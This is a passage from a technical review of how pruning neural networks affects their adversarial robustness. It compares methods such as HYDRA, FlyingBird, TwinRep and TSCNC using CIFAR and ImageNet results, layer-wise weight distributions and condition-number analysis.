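Each training figure is the test accuracy at the end of training plus the reported accuracy gap between training and test images. This assumes the gap was also measured at the end of training. The last column is relative to the small dense network.

Width and sparsity alone made almost no difference here. A ResNet-18 with a plain random mask is much wider than the small dense network, but its robust accuracy was only 0.3 points higher. Setting each layer's quota of weights in advance, while still choosing the weights at random within the layer, added another 2.7 points. FlyingBird, which also starts from such quotas but keeps changing the mask during training, added 1.2 more. Chen and colleagues measured these accuracies with a 20-step attack, and differences of a few tenths of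 a point may be due to chance.

The gain did not require a mask learned from the training data. Removing the smallest weights after training gave slightly lower robust accuracy than random masks with quotas, and SynFlow masks gave slightly higher accuracy. Because random and SynFlow masks don't depend on the data, Kumar and colleagues' effective parameter count can't explain why networks with those masks beat the small dense one, though it could contribute to FlyingBird's further gain.

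The distribution of weights among layers also complicates the results of Golubeva and colleagues. Their procedure removes weights from the largest layer until it is no larger than the next largest, then from both, and so on, so as a network widens, its weights shift from the large late layers to the smaller early ones. Timpl and colleagues built on the same code, so part of the benefit both groups found from width could come from a better distribution of weights. Theory doesn't settle whether width itself improves robustness. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, proved that width reduces average robustness in under-parameterised networks and improves it in over-parameterised ones.

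Networks with the same number of weights can also differ in computation. A convolutional layer uses each weight at every position in the image, and early layers cover more positions than late ones. The network with layer quotas therefore performs nearly six times as many operations per image as the small dense network. But extra computation can't explain all of the difference in robust accuracy, because a variant of FlyingBird that adjusts its own sparsity had 50.9 percent robust accuracy with fewer operations than the plain random mask.

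The choice of mask matters more when fewer weights remain. Merkle and colleagues used ordinary training and found that removing weights at random in rounds worked as well as removing the smallest ones, down to a sixteenth of the original number, with clean accuracy of about 86 percent either way. At a sixty-fourth, clean accuracy was 48.8 percent with random removal and 82.4 percent when they removed the smallest weights across the whole network. With adversarial training at 99 percent sparsity, HYDRA's VGG-16 was likewise 17 points more robust than the one Sehwag and colleagues trained from scratch.

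Some masks may do better because they are easier to train, not because they allow a better function. *Finding Dynamics Preserving Adversarial Winning Tickets* (2022) chooses a mask that makes the sparse network's adversarial training follow the dense network's as closely as possible. The resulting networks had accuracy comparable to the dense network's after the same number of passes through the data. Final accuracy alone can't distinguish these explanations, because it is low both when a mask trains badly and when it permits only fragile functions.

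### What remains for the number of weights to explain

Comparisons at equal parameter count show that the count doesn't fully explain robustness, but they don't show that it is unimportant. If two networks have the same architecture and parameter count and one is less robust, a lack of parameters can't explain the difference, but the more robust network may still be as robust as its size allows.

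In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Ye and colleagues, a network's size affected robust accuracy more than whether it was pruned or trained from scratch. Pruning a ResNet-18 from 11 million weights to 44,000 lowered robust accuracy by 11 points, about three times the advantage of pruning over training from scratch at that size. The smaller size also reduced robust accuracy by a larger proportion than it reduced the clean accuracy of ordinarily trained networks. After subtracting the 10 percent that a useless classifier scores, the pruned network kept 71 percent of the full network's robust accuracy, while an ordinarily trained network of the same size kept 88 percent of the full-sized version's clean accuracy. This pattern is what we would expect from a shortage of capacity, and it remained after pruning had corrected at least some of the training failure.

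Chen and colleagues also found that removing nine tenths of the weights lowered robust accuracy on training images, where poor generalisation can't be the cause. Accuracy fell from about 82 percent to between 60 and 68 percent, depending on the mask. The best robust accuracy on test images hardly changed, from 51.1 to 51.0 percent with FlyingBird. At this size, having fewer weights limits how well a network fits attacked images, but with a good mask it need not reduce robustness on new images.

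Even when the number of weights does limit a network, the number left when pruning makes it fail is a poor measure of how many the task requires. Schoots, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *The Propensity for Density in Feed-Forward Models*, trained fully connected MNIST networks of different widths to the same loss, then removed the smallest weights without retraining until clean accuracy had dropped by 5 percent. A network with 24,000 weights needed about 17,000 of them, and one with 1.9 million needed about 620,000, although the smaller network shows that the task can be done with far fewer. Robust accuracy could behave the same way, in which case its collapse at a given number of remaining weights would reflect how the trained network had spread its solution across its weights.

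## Causes of failure other than too few parameters

A pruned network can have enough weights and still lose its robustness. The weights may be in the wrong layers or form badly conditioned matrices, pruning may have removed the ones that robustness depended on, or training may fail to find good values for the remaining weights. One can test each cause by correcting it without adding weights and measuring how much robust accuracy recovers.

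### Robust accuracy on training images

Underfitting and poor generalisation both lower accuracy on attacked test images, so that accuracy alone can't distinguish them. A network that underfits misclassifies even its training images under attack, either because no setting of its weights would do better or because training didn't find one. If a network classifies its training images well under attack but fails on new ones, it generalises poorly, though it has enough parameters to fit its training data robustly. More parameters might still help, since robustness on new images can require far more of them, but so might more data or stopping training earlier.

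Chen and colleagues report enough to work out both accuracies. The sparse networks below come from FlyingBird. Training accuracy is again the test accuracy at the end of training plus the reported gap. For the last column, Chen and colleagues chose the stage of training with the highest robust accuracy on a separate set of held-out images.

| Network and data | Sparsity | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images, end of training | Robust accuracy, test images, best stage |
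|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0% | 82% | 43.6% | 51.1% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 80% | 75% | 46.4% | 51.6% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 90% | 68% | 48.1% | 51.0% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0% | 74% | 19.6% | 26.9% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 80% | 49% | 22.0% | 26.6% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 0% | 53% | 15.8% | 20.8% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 80% | 34% | 19.0% | 20.3% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 0% | 81% | 18.1% | 22.8% |
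| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 80% | 66% | 18.0% | 22.8% |

Removing 80 percent of the weights lowered robust accuracy on training images by 7 to 25 points, but the best test accuracy changed by about half a point at most. The dense networks had fitted many training images in ways that didn't carry over to new ones. A drop in training accuracy is therefore a sign of harm only if test accuracy drops too.

Both were lower in the small dense network that Chen and colleagues trained, which had as many weights as a ResNet-18 at 90 percent sparsity. This is underfitting, but FlyingBird did better on both with the same number of weights, so the number of weights alone can't explain it.

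At 99 percent sparsity, clean accuracy can sometimes show whether a network failed on its training images or only on test images. The VGG-16 that Sehwag and colleagues trained from scratch at that sparsity classified only 34.4 percent of unperturbed test images correctly, less than half the score of the small dense network, so it almost certainly failed on its training images too. The ResNet-18 pruned with PwoA to the same sparsity is harder to diagnose because it lost much of its robustness but little clean accuracy, which could happen with either kind of failure.

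### Layers with too few weights

Global pruning ranks all of a network's weights together by score and removes the lowest. This can remove every weight in one layer while leaving many in others. Unless a shortcut connection bypasses the empty layer, the network then gives every image the same output. *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* (Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues, 2020) explains which layer empties first and why.

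Many pruning methods score a weight $w$ by $w\,\partial R/\partial w$ or something close to it, where $R$ is the loss or another function of the network's output. The total score of a group of weights is the rate at which $R$ changes when they all grow by the same percentage. If all the weights into a ReLU neuron grow slightly and all the weights out of it shrink by the same factor, the output stays the same, so the incoming and outgoing weights have equal total scores. Every layer of a simple fully connected network without biases therefore has the same total score, and a layer with ten times as many weights has an average score ten times lower.

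Suppose a network has 10 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 neurons and 10 outputs. Its three layers then have 1,000, 10,000 and 1,000 weights. If the scores in each layer add up to 1,000, the average scores are 1, 0.1 and 1. If every score is also positive and within a factor of two of its layer's average, every weight in the middle layer scores lower than every weight in the other two, so global pruning removes the whole middle layer first.

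| Sparsity | Weights left in each layer, global pruning in one step | Weights left in each layer, equal percentages |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,000 / 400 / 1,000 | 200 / 2,000 / 200 |
| 90% | about 600 / 0 / 600 | 100 / 1,000 / 100 |
| 99% | about 60 / 0 / 60 | 10 / 100 / 10 |

Pruning every layer by the same percentage keeps some weights in the middle layer but leaves very few in the outer layers. At 99 percent sparsity, only ten weights connect to the inputs and ten to the outputs, and each possible connection between the hidden layers remains with a probability of 1 percent. If the remaining connections are random, the network's 120 weights form on average only $10 \times 10 \times 0.01 = 1$ complete path from input to output. Dividing the same 120 weights equally, with 40 in each layer, would give an average of $40 \times 40 \times 0.004 = 6.4$ paths.

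Recomputing the scores during pruning moves the network towards that balance. Once the middle layer is down to 1,000 weights, its average score equals that of the outer layers, and further pruning removes weights from all three equally. SynFlow, which Tanaka and colleagues built on this principle, prunes in 100 rounds, recomputing the scores each time. In their experiments on a VGG-16, it was the only method to reach the theoretical limit of one weight per layer without first emptying a layer.

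The layer that empties first depends on the score used for pruning. Tanaka and colleagues found that random pruning emptied the smallest layer first. Removing the smallest weights before training emptied the widest layer first, because standard initialisation gives wide layers smaller weights. Pruning by weight size after training can also cause layer collapse if done in too few rounds. Tanaka and colleagues suggest that more rounds prevent this because training between rounds makes a shrunken layer's weights larger relative to those in other layers.

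When a layer collapses completely, clean accuracy drops abruptly along with robust accuracy. Complete collapse therefore can't explain why a network stays accurate but loses its robustness, though a layer that keeps some weights, but too few, might.

Piras and colleagues tested how much a better distribution recovers. They pruned adversarially trained networks by weight size, and then repeated this with LAMP, a cheap rule that sets a separate percentage for each layer. These are the robust accuracies under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10:

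| Sparsity | ResNet-18, weight size alone | ResNet-18, with LAMP | VGG-16, weight size alone | VGG-16, with LAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 39.7% | 42.2% | 35.5% | 40.1% |
| 95% | 37.6% | 39.9% | 32.5% | 37.8% |
| 99% | 30.0% | 37.0% | 27.5% | 33.1% |

At 99 percent sparsity, redistributing the same number of weights across layers recovered 7 points in ResNet-18 and 5.6 in VGG-16. HYDRA, which chooses weights much more carefully but prunes every layer by the same percentage, reached 38.8 and 35.6 percent in the same benchmark. A better distribution thus closed at least two thirds of the gap between the simplest pruning rule and HYDRA. HARP, which learns both the importance scores and each layer's pruning percentage, reached 45.5 and 42.0 percent. Piras and colleagues suppose that its advantage comes from optimising the percentages, though HARP also started from somewhat more robust dense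 networks.

The starting distribution affects robust accuracy even when connections can move during training. Chen and colleagues started a variant of FlyingBird from six different distributions. It reached 49.1 percent robust accuracy when started with equal percentages, and between 50.6 and 51.3 percent with the other five distributions.

Evidence on connectivity itself is weaker. Timpl and colleagues attributed the decline of their sparsest networks to loose connections between layers, but didn't test this by repairing the connections. In *Correlation Analysis Between the Robustness of Sparse Neural Networks* (2021), Ben Amor, Stier and Granitzer built 100 small MNIST networks from random graphs and trained each from six kinds of initial weights. Networks with denser connections tended to be slightly less robust, but removing connections at random from an ordinary network also made it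 less robust. The correlations were mostly weak, and some have opposite signs in the paper's text and its table. These results don't support the connectivity explanation and are only weak evidence against it.

### Badly conditioned weight matrices

A weight matrix stretches some input directions more than others. Its condition number $\kappa$ is the largest stretching factor divided by the smallest. Pruning can change it a great deal, as these four matrices show:

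$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad D = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

$A$ stretches every vector by a factor of 1.41, so its condition number $\kappa$ is 1. Setting one weight to zero gives $B$, which stretches vectors by factors between 0.62 and 1.62, so $\kappa = 2.6$. Setting another to zero can give $C$ or $D$. The output of $C$ doesn't depend on the second input, so $\kappa$ is infinite. $D$ only swaps the inputs, so $\kappa = 1$. Both have two weights left, so conditioning depends on which weights remain as well as how many.

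If $y = Wx$ and a perturbation $\delta x$ changes the output by $\delta y$, then

$$\frac{\|\delta y\|}{\|y\|} \le \kappa(W) \, \frac{\|\delta x\|}{\|x\|}.$$

With $A$, changing the input by 10 percent of its length changes the output by exactly 10 percent. With $B$, the same change can alter the output by 26 percent, if the input lies in the direction that $B$ stretches least and the change lies in the direction that $B$ stretches most.

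Feng and colleagues use this inequality to reconcile two findings, that moderate sparsity can improve robustness and that extreme sparsity destroys it. On their account, removing weights at first makes the network smoother by reducing the size of its weight matrices. Eventually, whole rows or columns become zero, the condition number soars and this outweighs the smoothing. Their theorem states that

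$$\kappa(W) \ge \frac{L}{2\|W\|},$$

where $L$ is the local Lipschitz constant of the difference between two class scores and $\|W\|$ is the size of the weight matrix.

The theorem gives this account little support. In a linear classifier, $L$ is at most $\sqrt2\,\|W\|$ if $\|W\|$ is the largest stretching factor. The right-hand side of the theorem's inequality is then at most 0.71, which every condition number exceeds because none is below 1. A large condition number also doesn't make a function steep. $C$ has the same largest stretching factor as $A$, and an attacker who changes only the second input of $C$ achieves nothing. A classifier that turns 3,072 pixel values into ten scores has to ignore most input directions. Poor conditioning does harm when the information about the class lies in directions that a layer barely transmits, because a perturbation in a strongly transmitted direction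 can then overwhelm that information.

The experiments are more persuasive. The method, TSCNC, estimates how much removing each weight would change the adversarial loss, removes those with the smallest effect, and trains the rest adversarially with an added penalty. For weight matrices $W_l$, the penalty is

$$\lambda \sum_l \log\left(\tau + \|W_l\|_F^2\right),$$

where $\|W_l\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared weights in layer $l$, $\lambda = 0.001$ and $\tau = 0.0001$. Feng and colleagues tested a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack:

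| Method | Robust accuracy, 90% sparsity | Robust accuracy, 95% sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| HYDRA | 49.2% | 47.5% |
| MAD | 49.5% | 47.6% |
| TSCNC without the penalty | 49.9% | 45.6% |
| TSCNC with the penalty | 54.1% | 53.5% |

Halving the number of remaining weights lowered robust accuracy by 4.3 points without the penalty and by about half a point with it. At 95 percent sparsity, the robust accuracy of the network without the penalty was therefore 8 points lower than a network with that many weights can achieve.

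It is less clear that conditioning was the reason. Halving every weight in a layer reduces the penalty but leaves the condition number unchanged, because it also halves every stretching factor. The penalty limits the largest factor but doesn't keep the smallest from approaching zero. Feng and colleagues found lower condition numbers in networks trained with their method, but those networks also had smaller weights, which could improve robustness in other ways.

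The method may also improve training in general. Its VGG-16 reached 49.5 percent at 90 percent sparsity, while the best dense VGG-16 in the benchmark of Piras and colleagues reached 45.1 percent. Applying the penalty to a dense network would show how much of the gain depends on sparsity.

### Choosing which weights to keep

Robustness might depend on some of the small weights that the simplest pruning rule removes. HYDRA instead searches for the mask $m$ that gives the lowest adversarial loss when the trained weights $\theta$ stay fixed and at most $k$ of them survive:

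$$\min_{\|m\|_0 \le k} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta \odot m,\, x + \delta,\, y)\Big].$$

Gradient descent can't directly adjust a mask of zeros and ones, so HYDRA gives each weight an importance score and trains the scores instead. The network classifies images using only the weights whose scores are largest in absolute value, but each training step updates all the scores, so a weight can drop out and return. On CIFAR-10, the weights selected after 20 passes through the data become the mask, and adversarial training adjusts them for another 100 passes.

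The gains over removing the smallest weights grow with sparsity. Each pair of figures gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy:

| Network and data | Sparsity | Smallest weights removed | HYDRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-4, CIFAR-10 | 90% | 82.8 / 53.8 | 83.7 / 55.2 |
| WideResNet-28-4, CIFAR-10 | 95% | 79.3 / 48.8 | 82.7 / 54.2 |
| WideResNet-28-4, CIFAR-10 | 99% | 66.6 / 36.1 | 75.6 / 47.3 |
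| VGG-16, SVHN | 99% | 50.4 / 29.0 | 84.3 / 46.8 |
| WideResNet-28-4, SVHN | 99% | 82.8 / 45.3 | 82.2 / 52.4 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 95% | 45.0 / 19.6 | 47.1 / 21.4 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 99% | 24.8 / 9.8 | 31.5 / 13.0 |

These comparisons hold the number of weights fixed, so they show that much of the damage from the simpler rule was avoidable. They don't show that clean accuracy and robustness depend on different weights, because clean accuracy also rose in most rows, sometimes by more than robust accuracy. The exception is the WideResNet on SVHN at 99 percent sparsity, where HYDRA's robust accuracy was 7 points higher and its clean accuracy slightly lower. HYDRA also beat the simpler rule in networks with ordinary training.

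The robust loss alone wasn't enough to find a good mask either. Sehwag and colleagues start the scores in proportion to the trained weights, so the search begins from the mask they would get by removing the smallest weights. When they started from random scores instead, a VGG-16 at 90 percent sparsity ended with about 45 percent robust accuracy, less than the 47.7 percent from simply removing the smallest weights.

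Another of their experiments gives better evidence that clean and robust accuracy favour different weights. They searched an ordinarily trained VGG-16, which had 95.0 percent clean accuracy and no robust accuracy, for the half of its weights that best resisted attack. Without retraining, that half had 43.5 percent robust accuracy. They also searched an adversarially trained VGG-16, which had 82.7 percent clean accuracy, for the half with the best clean accuracy, and found one with 94.1 percent. But there are so many ways to choose half of 15 million weights that choosing them on the training data amounts to a form of training. The result may not carry over to 99 percent sparsity, where there are far fewer possible masks.

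Chen and colleagues found that masks chosen without regard to robustness can work well when enough adversarial training follows. Their method, RobustBird, trains a network until the set of its smallest weights stops changing much from one pass to the next, removes those weights, and then trains the rest adversarially. On CIFAR-100 at 90 and 95 percent sparsity, masks from ordinary training led to up to 1.3 points more robust accuracy than masks from adversarial training. This suggests that robustness does not depend on weights that only adversarial training can identify.

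### Sparse networks that are hard to train

Training sometimes fails completely on a sparse network that has enough parameters for a good solution. Sehwag and colleagues used MixTrain, a training method that comes with a proof of robustness, on a convolutional network for SVHN. The dense network had 77.0 percent clean accuracy and 56.9 percent verified robust accuracy. After they removed the smallest 95 percent of its weights and retrained it, the network gave every image the same label. With HYDRA's mask at the same sparsity, it reached 74.8 percent clean accuracy and 53.7 percent verified robust accuracy. Both pruned networks had the same number of weights in each layer, so neither the total number of weights nor their distribution among layers explains the failure.

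A similar failure occurred with adversarial training. When the pruning method of Ye and colleagues was used to make a MobileNet-v2, a network designed to be small, 99 percent sparse, its accuracy was 10 percent on both clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images. With HYDRA, another pruning method, the same network reached 39.7 percent on clean images and 26.4 percent on attacked ones. But the mask also changed in both cases, so the failures may have come from masks that allow only poor solutions.

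Letting weights grow back gives training more freedom without making the final network larger. Every 2,000 training steps, FlyingBird removes the smallest weights and adds the same number of new ones where the gradient of the loss is largest. The new weights start at zero. At first it replaces half of the weights each time, and this share shrinks as training proceeds. A fixed random mask with the same starting quota for each layer provides a comparison, again for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

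| Sparsity and mask | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images, best stage | Robust accuracy, test images, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, fixed | 72% | 51.1% | 46.7% |
| 80%, weights regrown | 75% | 51.6% | 46.4% |
| 90%, fixed | 64% | 49.7% | 48.0% |
| 90%, weights regrown | 68% | 51.0% | 48.1% |

Regrowth improved the fit to attacked training images by 3 to 4 points, so the networks with fixed masks had not reached the best fit possible with their number of weights. Test accuracy improved less, and the advantage had disappeared by the end of training. Piras and colleagues attribute FlyingBird's success to how it distributes weights among layers. But Chen and colleagues report the same number of operations per image for both kinds of network, which suggests that regrowth moved few weights between layers.

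Training can also start with more weights than the final network will have. In *Learning Adversarially Robust Sparse Networks via Weight Reparameterization*, Li, Qiu and colleagues did this with TwinRep, which doubles the number of trainable parameters by representing each weight as the product of two numbers. Since the product of two small numbers is even smaller, most weights end up very close to zero, and removing them partway through training does little damage. Multiplying the two numbers at the end restores a network of the original form.

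On CIFAR-10 at 99 percent sparsity, a VGG-16 trained with TwinRep had 42.1 percent robust accuracy under AutoAttack. HYDRA reached 37.2 percent, and BCS, a method that keeps the network sparse throughout training, reached 37.4 percent. The final networks were equally sparse, so HYDRA and BCS fell about 5 points short of what a VGG-16 that sparse can reach. But in a WideResNet-28-4, TwinRep and HYDRA were practically equal at 42.9 and 42.8 percent, with BCS at 40.2. In the benchmark of Piras and colleagues, which used no additional training images, TwinRep scored 3 points higher than HYDRA on VGG-16 and almost 3 points lower on ResNet-18. Extra parameters during training can evidently help, but not in every architecture.

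Longer training doesn't seem to be a general remedy. Sehwag and colleagues varied the length of HYDRA's mask search from one pass to 100 and found that five passes brought large gains, with diminishing returns after that. Chen and colleagues trained their networks for 200 passes. At 90 percent sparsity, each network ended 1.3 to 3.2 points less robust on test images than at its best stage, so further passes would probably have reduced robustness more. A network that still underfits has more to gain from longer training, as HYDRA's weak ImageNet results after short training suggest.
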